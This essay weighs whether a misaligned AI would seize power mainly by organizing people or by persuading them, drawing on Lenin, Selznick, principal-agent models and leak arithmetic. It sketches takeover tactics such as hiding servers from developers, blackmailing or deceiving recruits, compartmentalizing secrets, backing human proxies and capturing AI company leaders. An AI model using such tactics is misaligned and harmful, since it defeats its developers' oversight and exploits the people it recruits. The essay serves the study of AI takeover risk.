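# Organization or Persuasion: How a Misaligned AI Might Gain Power Through People

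## What the question asks

Some research on AI risk studies systems that might try to gain power against the wishes of the people who built them. A program can copy files and send messages by itself, but people still have to repair power lines, drive trucks and guard buildings, so such a system might have to get people to act for it. Writers disagree about how it would do that, and some doubt that it would need people much at all.

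### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers shape a modern AI system mostly by training it on examples and feedback, and the result can differ from what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that the answers were correct, but no better at finding correct ones. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained a game-playing system to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

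Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains power that people can no longer take back. An AI that fools one company for a week, until the company notices and switches it off, has not taken over. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe the basic worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI systems whose goals do not fit human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and may then choose to disempower the people trying to control them.

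Much of the same literature also uses a related term, "loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people who use it usually have takeover by capable, misaligned AIs in mind, though humans could also lose control in other ways, such as by relying on AI for so many decisions that nobody is really supervising any more. Takeover doesn't have to mean human extinction. Probably nobody can say exactly how much power AIs would have to hold, or how firmly, to count as having taken over.

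### Why an AI might need people

In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, what AI systems would need in order to do without people. She calls this milestone a self-sufficient AI population, meaning that if every human suddenly died, the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. Robots would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, construct buildings and keep the electricity running. Present machines are a long way from this, and even combine harvesters need people to bring in a harvest. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra points out that without people, output in any major sector of the economy would fall to zero.

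In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, try to estimate how much AI depends on people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. Lee arrives at a similar figure for a hypothetical society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. They disagree more sharply about how long AI will go on needing people. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be fully self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty.

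The number of people whose help decides whether a takeover succeeds could be far smaller than the number needed to keep the machines running. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold power firmly while people still did key physical work for them. Many of those tens of millions of people are presumably miners, electricians and drivers who might keep going to work as usual. In the conversation with Lee, she adds that once AIs need only thousands of humans, or hundreds, a few "coerced people or willing defectors" start to matter a great deal.

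An AI that cares nothing for people would still have a reason to deal with them while it depends on them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as a division of resources. The AI works at full productivity only if humans receive at least the share that sustains their labor, institutions and infrastructure. If they receive less, its productivity drops to some fraction of the full rate, and that fraction measures how independent of humans it is. For example, suppose the human share is 10% and the AI could manage 30% of full productivity alone. If it gives humans their share, it works at the full rate with 90% of the resources, for an output of 90. If it keeps everything, its output is 30, so it does better by giving humans their share. Once robots and better AI raise that 30 above 90, an indifferent AI stops doing so. Everything that follows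 about winning, hiring or directing people applies most strongly before that point.

### Four ways to get someone to act

A misaligned AI might need a technician to connect a rack of servers in a building that the AI's developers don't know about, so that a copy of it can run there. The AI could persuade her, perhaps by convincing her that it deserves to go on existing. It could pay her well and discourage questions. It could coerce her by threatening to publish her private messages. Or it could send a work order from what looks like an ordinary hosting company, and she would connect the rack as a routine job without knowing whom the work served.

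If someone tells the technician the truth, her response depends on the case. The persuaded technician already knows it and carries on. The paid one may also carry on if the money is good enough, while the coerced one is looking for a way out and the unaware one may well call the police. In all four cases she is a recruit, meaning a person who does something for the AI, for whatever reason. The categories overlap a little. A fake work order is a modest act of persuasion because it gives the technician a false belief, but it takes no great skill, since she already believes that racks need connecting and that customers pay their bills.

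An organizer can use all four ways of getting people to act, so organization is not a fifth. Even one rack needs a lease on the building, a power contract, a delivery of chips and an inspector who does not look too closely. The landlord might be a believer, the inspector a victim of blackmail, the accountant well paid and the delivery driver unaware of anything odd. Somebody has to work out which jobs the plan requires, give each to a person who can do it, check that the power is on, and make sure the chips do not arrive before the lease begins. Persuasion and organization also overlap because a campaign to change a million minds needs staff, schedules and somebody to check what went out.

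### The same three words in a strike

Persuasion means changing what people believe or want by communicating with them. For example, in a pay dispute at a bus depot with 300 drivers, one driver might think the company's offer is fair, then change her mind when a colleague shows her what drivers across town earn.

Another 180 drivers have thought for months that the offer was poor but have done nothing about it. A text message on Thursday night brings 150 of them to the gate on Friday morning without changing anyone's opinion. This is mobilization, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold.

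Organization means assigning tasks to many people, checking that they do them, and fitting the results together. The strike needs this by Friday noon, when everyone is standing at the front gate and the depot's other two are uncovered. The night shift has no pickets, and some families will run out of money in the second week. A few drivers draw up a list that assigns each gate to a named crew. They phone at four in the morning to check that the crew is there, and they time the strike fund's payments so that nobody goes back to work the day before talks resume.

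Other writers use the same words with different meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines persuasion as the ability to convince others to hold certain beliefs or take certain actions, which would include the Thursday text message. It lists delegating tasks separately, under "agentic capabilities", along with planning and tool use. The union organizer Jane McAlevey gave "organizing" a wider meaning in her book *No Shortcuts* (2016), from which the Agricultural Justice Project's *Advocacy, Mobilizing, & Organizing* reprints a passage. For McAlevey, mobilizing means repeatedly turning out the same committed activists under the direction of professional staff. Organizing means drawing in a growing mass of people who never took part before and who then help plan the strategy. Her "organizing" therefore includes a good deal of persuasion, and staff who hand out tasks and check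 them would count as mobilizing. Her definitions would partly settle the dispute about AI in advance, in favor of organization, which is a good reason to use the narrower ones.

McAlevey also distinguishes between what people think and what they do. In an interview with The Nation, she contrasts opinion polls with what she calls structure tests, and accepts a Michigan ballot on collective bargaining as an example. The campaign could not get most union households to vote for it, even in the heartland of the United Auto Workers, the car workers' union. Similarly, a survey showing that 180 drivers at the depot dislike the offer would not show how many will stand at a gate before dawn.

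Revolutionary parties face the same work as a strike committee, and one of them, the Bolsheviks, is the model for the view that organization comes first. Their leader, Lenin, wanted what is usually called a vanguard party, led by committed, full-time revolutionaries who must follow its decisions. The Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks began as factions of one Marxist party, which split in 1903. Lenin wanted to admit only people who personally took part in a party organization, while Martov, for the future Mensheviks, would also admit people who assisted it. Andre Liebich cautions in the encyclopedia entry *Mensheviks* that the contrast between hard Bolsheviks and soft Mensheviks grew sharper in retrospect. The Socialist Revolutionaries were a separate party of peasants, workers and intellectuals, whose program included taking land out of private ownership (Alice Pate, *Socialist Revolutionaries*).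 Gaida (2014), in *Governments, Parliaments and Parties (Russian Empire)*, gives the Socialist Revolutionaries 1,000,000 members, the Bolsheviks 350,000 and the Mensheviks 200,000 in the autumn of 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized power.

### What "main lever" means

The main lever is whichever ability, persuasion or organization, would add more to a misaligned AI's chance of taking over if it were increased. The comparison starts with an imagined AI that matches the best humans at both and has some chance of taking over. In one case, its persuasion rises far above the human best while its organizing stays the same. In the other, only its organizing rises that far. Sorting imagined takeovers into two groups would not settle the question, because organizing and persuading people each involve the other.

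Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance is 2% at the start, 5% with superhuman persuasion alone and 9% with superhuman organization alone. The gains are 3 and 7 percentage points (pp, the difference between two percentages), so organization is the main lever. If both gains were near zero, neither ability would be a main lever. Raising both together might take the chance to 30%, much more than the separate gains would suggest, because each ability makes the other more useful. Organization would still rank first, but any division of credit for that 30% between the two abilities would be hard to justify.

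This comparison can only be a thought experiment, and even then it needs some care. Both abilities start at the human best rather than at zero, because an AI that could not persuade anyone would gain much less from brilliant organizing. Both imagined systems must also have the same number of copies. Ten thousand copies of an AI can hold ten thousand conversations or supervise ten thousand work crews at once, so if only one system had them, the comparison would credit persuasion or organization with the effect of numbers. There is also no common unit for how "far above" the human best each ability is. Persuasion may have a low ceiling because people grow wary, or organization may have one because even a perfect plan has to wait for concrete to set. A fair amount of the disagreement is about those ceilings.

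The comparison also assumes an AI strong enough to attempt a takeover but not so strong that success is easy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AIs in question could take over very easily and by many different paths. If that is right, their chance of success is already near 100%, and improving either ability could add almost nothing.

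There are three positions. The organization view is that superhuman organization would add more, because willing or hireable people are fairly easy to find and the hard part is getting them to act as one. The persuasion view is that superhuman persuasion would add more, because an AI that could win over the right people would gain whatever organizations they already command. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that chooses a set of human proxies and helps them take over a nation, though its author expects that there are quicker paths. The third view is that both would add little, because the AI would rely on machines or on authority that people had already given it.

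## The case for organization

The organization view rests on the idea that willing people are easier to find than anyone who can combine their efforts. That idea is much older than AI, and Lenin argued for it fifteen years before the Bolsheviks took power, citing the failures of his own movement.

### Lenin and the study circles

In *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), Lenin described how the Russian Marxist circles of the previous few years had tended to end. A few students got to know some workers and began to teach them. The students had no long-term plan and no contact with older members of the movement or with other circles in the same city. They still won the sympathy of workers and money from some educated people, and were soon writing leaflets, starting a local newspaper and talking about a demonstration. Then the police arrested them. The police had usually known the leaders since their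 student days and had waited until they had enough evidence for a case. They left a few members at liberty "for breeding", so that these members would form another circle the police could raid.

The students were quite successful at persuading people, but their circles never lasted. Lenin quotes B-v, a writer in a rival journal, who estimated that a young agitator could work for four to six months before the arrests came. Each raid removed the people who knew the local factories, so the next circle had to start from nothing. Poor organization also made persuasion harder, because some workers began to avoid intellectuals, whose carelessness brought the police.

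B-v concluded that Russia produced too few people fit for revolutionary work. Lenin disagreed: "There are no people — yet there is a mass of people." He thought that every class contained discontented people who would help in some small way, but that the movement had nobody who could arrange work for them. He had heard of a factory inspector who passed information to the Marxists and complained of never knowing whether it reached anyone or was of any use. Lenin believed that postal clerks, railway staff, customs officials and even some people at court would do similar small favors if an organization could use them.

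Lenin's remedy was a small body of full-time revolutionaries with long training in dealing with the political police. He argued that no movement lasts without a stable group of leaders, and that a larger crowd needs such a group more because demagogues can mislead it more easily. He also claimed that a small core would let more people take part in the movement, because it could divide the work into small tasks. Many people who could never become revolutionaries could do one of these tasks, and the police would struggle to build a case against someone whose only offense was a minor errand. Someone has to coordinate the tasks, so specialization requires centralization. Lenin wanted to centralize only the secret work, and he thought trade unions and reading circles should stay as broad and loose as possible.

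Lenin planned to use a newspaper to connect the organization at first. *Lenin and the Party*, a chapter of the book *From Marx to Lenin*, quotes his description of an all-Russian paper as a "collective organiser". The people who carried the paper from town to town would already form the skeleton of a party, whatever readers thought of the articles.

The same chapter gives some reasons for caution. It argues that Lenin used the issue of organization to attack rivals in a political quarrel. He treated anyone who disagreed with his plan for the party as an opponent of revolutionary Marxism, and he left the real differences over strategy largely undiscussed. He also promised both secrecy and complete mutual confidence, which rarely go together. Lenin later conceded that an incapable person might gain great power in a secret organization, but he still ruled out elections.

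Lenin also gave persuasion a large role. He held that workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unionism, so socialists had to bring them socialist ideas from outside. He also said that people would never do even the small jobs unless they were convinced the jobs were necessary. His book therefore supports a narrower claim than it is often used to illustrate, namely that organization is what runs short when a good deal of sympathy already exists. Whether the Bolsheviks of 1917 resembled the party he had described is a separate question.

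### Selznick's combat party

Half a century later, the American sociologist Philip Selznick tried to explain how communist parties gained influence far beyond their numbers. His book *The Organizational Weapon* appeared in 1952, at the height of American alarm about communism, and drew on Leninist writings and the records of official hearings. According to Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, Selznick thought communists cared less about converting the masses than about capturing a society's institutions, such as unions, veterans' groups and youth organizations. They would use each captured group as a base for reaching the next.

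The instrument was what Selznick called a combat party. It chose its members carefully, indoctrinated and trained them, cut them off from outside influences and allowed no argument about its aims. In Selznick's phrase, this turned the members of a voluntary association into "disciplined and deployable political agents". In an ordinary association such as a tennis club, a member would refuse if the secretary asked them to move to another city and join the club there. A company can ask roughly that of an employee, and Selznick's party could ask it of its members, even though they had joined voluntarily.

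A hypothetical union branch illustrates how discipline can make up for small numbers. The branch has 1,000 members, of whom 60 come to a typical monthly meeting. If 35 of the 60 belong to the party, and all of them stay to the end and vote the same way, 3.5% of the membership carries every motion. Selznick listed four things a party must do to gain and use this kind of control. It must gain access to the branch, which the 35 do by joining; neutralize rival leaders, perhaps by discrediting the treasurer; make its position legitimate, so that members accept the new officers as their own; and mobilize the branch in the direction the party wants. Hardly anyone in the branch has to become a communist, and the 35 campaign hard throughout for the wage claim that the other 965 already support.

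Selznick's model is relevant to the dispute about AI because the persuasion view also relies on existing organizations. For example, an AI that wins over a general gains control of the army. Selznick describes another way to gain control of an organization, in which a few well-placed and well-coordinated people take over its offices one at a time while the members keep their existing beliefs. His model fits best in countries where communist doctrine had little appeal, though he held that it described communist parties everywhere.

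Herbert Blumer, also a sociologist, admired the book, but his one criticism was that Selznick paid too little attention to the many cases in which communist tactics failed. Blumer wanted to know about the organizations that held out, because they would show what makes an organization hard to capture. The omission is more serious than he makes it sound. If communists had tried to capture a hundred unions and succeeded in five, a history of those five would look much the same as a history of five unions captured in five attempts, with the same secret groups and packed meetings. A reader would greatly overestimate how well the method worked.

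A harsher review, Harris (1952), *Old Fables in New Jargon*, appeared in the Marxist journal *The New International*. Harris denied that any such party had existed before Stalin remade the parties of the Third International, the Moscow-led association of communist parties. Harris wrote that Lenin's own party had factions and that its members openly criticized the leadership. But Harris was defending Lenin and had to treat the Bolsheviks' 1921 ban on factions as a temporary and undemocratic lapse, which weakens the point somewhat.

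Harris's other, more fundamental argument is that organization has no independent weight, because parties take their form from the classes and political aims they serve. If communist leaders wanted nothing but power, Harris asked, why did French communists stay loyal to Moscow, and where did the next generation of members come from? A technique for directing people does not explain why they agree to be directed. Proponents of the AI version of the organization view have to explain this too, and they usually answer that most recruits would be doing what looked like ordinary work for ordinary pay. That probably accounts for the electrician and the delivery driver, but it explains less well why anyone would take a serious risk for the AI or stay on when things went wrong.

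### What would change with an AI

The first limit on a human organizer is attention. Someone who works forty hours a week can give six people almost seven hours each, but 1,296 people less than two minutes each. An AI with enough computers could assign every recruit a full-time copy of itself. Lenin's factory inspector would have had an answer the same evening, with thanks and perhaps a follow-up question. A recruit who got stuck could ask for help at any hour, and a copy that knew her well would notice sooner than a busy manager that she was about to quit.

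The copies could also share one plan. A human leader works through deputies who have their own careers to think about and their own ideas of the plan. Selznick's party went to great lengths to make its members reliable, indoctrinating them and banning argument. Copies of one AI start out alike, and when the plan changes, they can all read the new version immediately, without anyone having to relay it.

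The copies would not stay entirely alike, though. A copy that has spent a month talking to a dock manager knows things the others don't and may come to different conclusions about what should happen next. Something also has to read 1,296 reports and decide between them when they conflict. This is probably the hardest part of the job, and adding copies does not eliminate it.

People also limit how closely they monitor work. A foreman walks past a few times a day. An AI could follow a job continuously through whatever the recruit sends it, and compare one person's account of a delivery with another's. It could also keep complete records, which is where it would differ most from the study circles. When police arrested an agitator in St. Petersburg, the circles lost everything that person had learned about the factories. If one copy of an AI stopped running, another could read its files and continue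 the conversation from the same point.

The central claim of the organization view is that an AI could gain power through people without being more charming or convincing than a decent manager. Its advantages would come from numbers, memory and consistency, which computers have in abundance, while superhuman persuasion would require a further discovery about how to change minds. The argument assumes that an AI can manage people competently, which trials of AI managers can test.

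### Teleoperated people

The technician who connects a rack of servers needs skill, and skilled people are harder to find than willing ones. *Teleoperated Humans* (Kaufman, 2026) argues that AI could greatly narrow that difference. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs about technology and AI risk, expects that in the near future AI will act in the world by telling people what to do, rather than through robots as people usually imagine, because many things that are hard for robots are easy for people. Satellite navigation already works this way. The software chooses the route, while the driver steers and watches for cyclists.

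Kaufman's main example is getting a small music program into Apple's App Store. Kaufman asked Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to guide the process. It worked out which tasks the submission involved, changed the program to fit Apple's rules and built it. It gave Kaufman the tasks it could not do: recording a demonstration video that involved whistling, registering as a developer, tidying up the store description and clicking through a series of pages in the order the AI gave. Apple accepted the program at the first attempt without comments. Kaufman, an amateur, would not have expected to manage that alone.

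The jobs most likely to go the same way, according to the essay, have fairly simple movements, allow time to stop and think, and pay people mainly for knowledge and judgment. Kaufman believes that most people could do most of an electrician's work with an expert looking over their shoulder, and points out that apprentices learn this way. Heating and air conditioning work would probably change first, since it often needs no license, followed by electrical work and later by surgery. The AI would not have to cover a whole occupation, since novices might do 90% of the work under its direction while some of the former professionals did the other 10%.

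Lenin wanted operations so small that almost anyone could carry one out. Kaufman describes an arrangement that would have the same effect without making the operations smaller, because the AI has the knowledge and the recruit does the manual work. Recruits would then understand less of the work and be easy to replace if they left. Kaufman did not try to learn how the submission process worked, paid just enough attention to avoid doing anything stupid, and expects people to stop paying even that much attention as the systems improve.

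The example is weak evidence about takeover. Kaufman chose the goal, knew what each step was for and could have stopped at any point. By the essay's own account, nearly all of the work happened on a computer. Kaufman's account of driving also suggests a limit, since software can tell a driver where to turn but could hardly talk a non-driver through traffic, where decisions take a fraction of a second and mistakes can kill people. Repairing a live power line in a storm seems closer to driving than to filling in forms for Apple, so for jobs like that an AI would still have to find someone with the skill.

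Kaufman thinks this development is mostly bad, mainly because it would speed up AI progress and leave less time to deal with the consequences. It would also make taking orders from a computer unremarkable. A stranger's AI directing someone through a wiring job would attract some curiosity today, but it would be routine in the economy Kaufman expects.

### How intentions get lost

Telling people what to do is only part of directing them. The principal-agent problem is economists' name for the difficulty of getting someone to do what you want when you cannot fully see what they do. The "agent" here is a person, and the principal is whoever wants the job done. Suppose the strike committee at the bus depot pays a driver to watch the back gate from four until eight in the morning, and at seven some buses get out. The committee cannot tell whether she went home at six or stayed and was unable to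 stop them alone. It could send someone to check on her, but then it would need a second reliable person. It could pay her only if no bus leaves, but that would punish her for bad luck.

The trouble grows when orders pass through several people. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms can't grow without limit because of control loss, the share of a leader's intentions that is lost on the way down a hierarchy. He illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person copied the previous person's drawing. After eighteen copies, an owl had become a recognizable cat. Williamson's point was that reports going up a large organization and orders coming down it lose some of their meaning in the same way, even when everyone wants the same thing. They lose more when subordinates have other aims.

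The model's two main quantities are the span of control, *s*, which is the number of people one manager directs, and α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. There are *sⁿ* workers *n* levels below the top, and if α is the same at every level, a fraction α*ⁿ* of the leader's intentions reaches them.

The following figures are illustrative. Each manager directs six people, and each level passes on 80% of what it receives. Each worker costs 50 a day to employ and would produce 100 a day by doing exactly what the leader wanted. The example leaves out managers' pay, which Williamson's model includes.

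| Levels below the leader | Workers | Share of intentions that survives | Total daily surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 80% | 180 |
| 2 | 36 | 64% | 504 |
| 3 | 216 | 51% | 259 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 41% | −11,716 |

With four levels, 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the leader's intentions survive, and a worker who costs 50 produces only 41. The best size for this organization is 36 workers. Growing to 216 cuts the surplus in half, and growing to 1,296 turns it into a loss. Williamson showed more generally that an organization has a best number of levels, which rises with α.

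If one manager could direct all 1,296 workers personally, there would be a single level, and 80% of the manager's intentions would reach the work. Each worker would bring in 30 more than he or she cost, for a surplus of 38,880 a day. No human can do this, because the manager would have only two minutes a week for each worker, and α would fall far below 80%. An AI with a copy for each worker might be able to. Even if the copies followed the central plan only 95% faithfully, 76% of its intentions would reach the work. The organization view depends heavily on this possibility. The AI would direct more than a thousand people as closely as a manager directs a team of six, and the same reasoning would apply to a hundred thousand.

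How much the AI gains depends on how much human hierarchies lose between levels. If each level passed on 95% instead of 80%, 81% would survive four levels, and direct supervision would raise that only to 95%. There is some reason to think that good organizations do better than the example. In data from 215 departments, control based on checking results passed down through three levels with fairly little loss, while control based on watching how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. A chain store, for example, can judge a branch by its takings without knowing how the manager talks to the staff. Armies, railways and supermarkets all employ far more than 1,296 people, and they mostly work.

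Calvo et al. reach a related conclusion using a theoretical model. In it, control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking on them. It can limit size if they know when checks happen, because they can work during the inspection and rest afterwards. This partly supports the organization view, because a recruit whom an AI monitors continuously can never safely slack off. But a human firm could get much of the same benefit from a few surprise inspections, so constant monitoring would add less than the table suggests.

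However many layers of managers the AI removes, the human workers at the lowest level remain. A copy of the AI may understand the plan perfectly and still fail to get a tired warehouse worker to understand it or care about it. Removing managers doesn't recover the 20% lost in that last step.

### Large secrets leak

The main objection to the idea that a misaligned AI might gain power through people is that it would be running a conspiracy, and conspiracies with many members come to light. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of giving the plan away, the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is 1%, which is a guess and perhaps a generous one, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 10 people and 63% with 100. With 1,000 people a leak is nearly certain, and the secret would survive about once in 23,000 attempts. To keep the risk at 10% with 1,000 people, each person's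 chance of giving the plan away would have to be about 1 in 9,500.

The journal *Svoboda* claimed that the police could wipe out a dozen wise men more easily than a hundred fools. Lenin answered that the dozen would be far harder to unearth. The formula supports his answer. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 11% for a group of twelve and 63% for a group of a hundred. Lenin also expected his dozen to be trained well enough to lower each person's risk.

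Real people do not leak independently. If there is an even chance that nobody in a group of 100 would ever talk, because of some loyalty they all share, and an even chance that each has a 2% probability of talking, the average probability per person is still 1%, but the chance of a leak falls from 63% to 43%. A leak defeats the plan only if somebody believes the story and acts on it before the plan has gone too far. But the police of Lenin's day also put informers into the circles, and one informer who stays in place can do more damage than several people who talk once.

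Secrecy makes an organization harder to control. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro treats terrorist groups as organizations with a severe principal-agent problem. Leaders want a certain amount of violence against certain targets, and they want their money spent on it. The people who carry out the attacks may prefer more violence or other targets, or may keep some of the money. Leaders therefore ask for reports and receipts, as a company would. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had memos, organization charts and personnel forms. But a government can find the reports, and it can follow people home from the meetings held to discuss them. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy West Point, describes this as a trade-off between maintaining security and exercising command and control. In comparative case studies, Shapiro looks at how groups in the same conflict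 dealt with the trade-off, and he finds that the differences between them fit the theory.

Supporters of the organization view reply that the formula should count only people who know the secret. If an AI had 1,000 recruits and 990 of them believed they were working for a hosting company, *n* would be 10 and the risk would be back at about 10%. The technician who connected the rack could tell the police only that she had connected it. Human conspirators have always tried to tell people no more than they need to know, but someone has to know the whole plan, and so do a fair number of deputies if the work is complicated. With an AI, the copies could fill those roles, and it is conceivable that no human would know what the work was for.

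This reply has some force, but recruits who think they have an ordinary job will do only ordinary things. They will not break into a building or stand in front of a police line, and they will stop when a request looks strange. If a plan has any step that only a knowing participant would take, the AI will have to persuade, bribe or threaten someone into taking it, at the point where the stakes are highest.

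Uninformed recruits also leave evidence. A thousand people doing real jobs produce leases, invoices, deliveries, electricity bills and bank transfers, which exist whether or not anyone talks. If each recruit has a 1% chance of reporting something odd, there will be about ten reports. Each would look trivial by itself, and they might go to ten different banks, landlords and police stations. Whether anyone connects them depends a good deal on how well banks, cloud companies and investigators share what they notice.

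Complete records, which looked like one of the AI's great advantages, are also a risk to it. Lenin saw this danger on a much smaller scale when some of his opponents drafted 52 paragraphs of rules for a secret workers' organization, with a fund and monthly accounts for the subscribers. He called the fund a paradise for the police. An AI that kept a full file on every recruit would have far more detailed records, stored on computers that someone owns and can search. These files might contain the whole plan, while an arrested courier knows only a small part of it. The recruits would also hold part of the record. An AI that gives someone constant, detailed direction does it in messages, and the closer the direction, the more that person can show to a friend, a lawyer or a journalist when he or she begins to have doubts.

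## The case for persuasion

A recruit who believes in the AI's cause is less likely to take its messages to a journalist. Persuading people who already lead others would help the AI even more, since an AI that won over a general would not have to hire soldiers. Writers on AI risk have discussed both possibilities for more than a decade, and they disagree a good deal about how persuasive an AI would have to be.

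### Superpowers, tools and a prediction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which abilities would matter most to an AI that wanted to control the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. An AI could use social manipulation to talk its way out of confinement, gain human supporters and steer governments or companies. Bostrom called such an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeded what the rest of civilization could do combined, so an AI that was only more persuasive than the best salesman would fall far short.

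Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six abilities and did not rank it above the others. The list does not include the ability to direct large numbers of people, and strategy is the closest item. He thought one pliable helper would probably be enough, because the AI would soon have machines of its own. With only one helper, the AI would have little need to organize people.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, considered much weaker systems: software that tests which message works on whom, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and coaching software that tells a person what to say next. None of these needs to plan or have goals, and crude versions already existed, so they could become powerful before AI matched humans in general. One reason to expect this was that some ways of changing a person's mind work only after a lot of refinement. No human has enough conversations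 to refine them, but a system with records of millions of conversations might be able to.

Small improvements could matter too. Suppose each person who hears a slogan passes it on to one new person on average. If a tool raises that average by 10%, after twenty rounds the slogan will reach almost seven times as many people per round as at the start. But Kokotajlo expected progress to be slow and defenses to improve as well. He thought society would probably get somewhat worse at telling what is true, partly because people would use the tools on themselves to strengthen beliefs they already held. This falls far short of an AI gaining power through persuasion, though it would make dangerous AI harder to deal with.

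Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a bolder claim in October 2023. In a post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he said he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no argument for this in the post. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) judged that he had been right, largely because some people had become dangerously attached to chatbots. But cult leaders and confidence tricksters also get that kind of hold on people, so these cases are poor evidence of superhuman persuasion.

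In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), Altman described a stranger possibility to the economist Tyler Cowen. If the whole world talks to one AI model that keeps learning from the conversations, the model might slowly convince everyone of something without intending to. Altman called this AI accidentally taking over the world. Cowen answered that people are pretty hard to persuade, and Altman hoped he was right. A model deliberately seeking power would have the same audience.

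### A portfolio of proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* comes closest to a plan. It grew out of a debate between its author and a friend, who held that there is mostly an efficient market for power. In an efficient financial market, other investors have already taken any easy profit. Ambitious people have likewise long looked for easy ways to gain power, so few should remain, and anyone who finds a new one will meet resistance. The author replied by pointing to Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte. If they could take over a country, a somewhat more capable AI could help somebody else do it.

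The AI would begin by backing many proxies, meaning people it helps to gain power. They might include an ambitious colonel, a few party politicians and a popular preacher. Most would make no progress, and the AI would drop them and put more effort into the rest.

The AI would then wait for a crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and the author sees no reason why an AI could not also fail for years first. The AI could also help cause a crisis, since much of Leninism is advice on how to make a stable society unstable, and AI might cause enough unemployment to do this without any plot. Once a proxy ruled a country, they could order people to build whatever the AI needed to stop depending on people. Dictators never have complete control, but the author thinks they have enough for this purpose, as Stalin did when he got his atomic bomb.

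A reader of the post asked what an AI would do with power won this way if it still could not run an economy without humans. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots were ready.

"Organization or Persuasion" also denies that dictators are simply lucky. Hardly anyone sets out to rule a country, yet many dictators plainly did, and Lenin and Hitler even wrote about their plans years in advance. If luck decided everything, such ambition would be as rare among dictators as among other people. This is a fair point, but it shows only that ambition helps. Ambitious people might still have little chance of gaining power, with luck deciding which of them succeed.

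The portfolio is supposed to solve that problem by backing many proxies. Suppose each proxy has a 1 in 200 chance of taking over a country. If the AI backs 200 of them and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. But if each also has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the probability of exposure is 87%. Failures would probably not be independent, because one scandal about AI-backed candidates could discredit them all.

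However, the proxies might have very little to expose. A politician who takes advice from an AI is doing what many politicians now do, and may sincerely believe the ideas are his own. This gives persuasion an advantage over hiring unaware recruits, because a politician who believes in a cause may do extraordinary things for it without ever suspecting where the belief came from.

Two details of the plan fit poorly with the view that persuasion comes first. One is the choice of Lenin, who is also an example for the organization view. The other is surveillance, which the author expects to ease the principal-agent problem for future dictators because AI would let them see much more of what their officials were doing. This would help dictators check their officials' work, rather than persuade them.

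In a shorter version of the plan, the AI persuades the head of an AI company. "Organization or Persuasion" names Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as obvious targets. People in such jobs tend to expect AI to turn out well, and most people think kindly of things they helped to make. A company captured by its own AI could hide spyware in the code its models write for customers everywhere and reach almost a billion people through its chat service. The paper offers no real evidence that these executives would be easy to fool. They also hear more warnings about deceptive AI than almost anyone else, though that may not protect them.

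### Recruits and commanders

Every organization has to recruit before it can do anything else. The technician must agree to connect the rack before anyone can check that she has done it. Even the small jobs in Lenin's plan required some conviction. Money can replace conviction for routine work, but someone who takes a serious risk for money may also take money from the other side.

People who care about an AI may even organize themselves. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likable but not especially clever AI that several talented people become attached to. With little or no prompting, they improve it, introduce it to a politician who normally avoids computers, and discredit people who want to restrict it. Five fairly able people with different skills, who trust each other because they all trust the AI, could get a lot done. The same reader adds that such a group would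 need engineers and security experts, who so far seem unusually resistant to falling for chatbots.

The recruiting argument shows that some persuasion has to come before organization, but not that it has to be superhuman. Armies, churches and criminal gangs have all used ordinary human persuaders to recruit members. An AI that matched the best of them might attract more people than it could usefully employ, and would then have to work out what to do with them.

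The better argument for persuasion is that it can capture an existing organization. An army or a large company has already found its people, trained them and arranged to pay them, and most of them do what the person at the top wants without asking why. In the hierarchy of 1,296 workers described earlier, each of four levels passes on 80% of what it receives. If the AI persuades only the leader, who carries out 80% of what it wants, about 33% of its intentions reach the work, the equivalent of 425 perfectly obedient workers. An AI that recruited and supervised people directly, with 76% of its intentions reaching them, would need about 560 recruits to match that, and would have to pay them.

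The figures overstate how much power an AI could gain through persuasion, because they are calculated as if subordinates follow odd orders as reliably as normal ones. A bank's staff will probably approve a strange loan if the chairman insists, but they will not storm a parliament for him.

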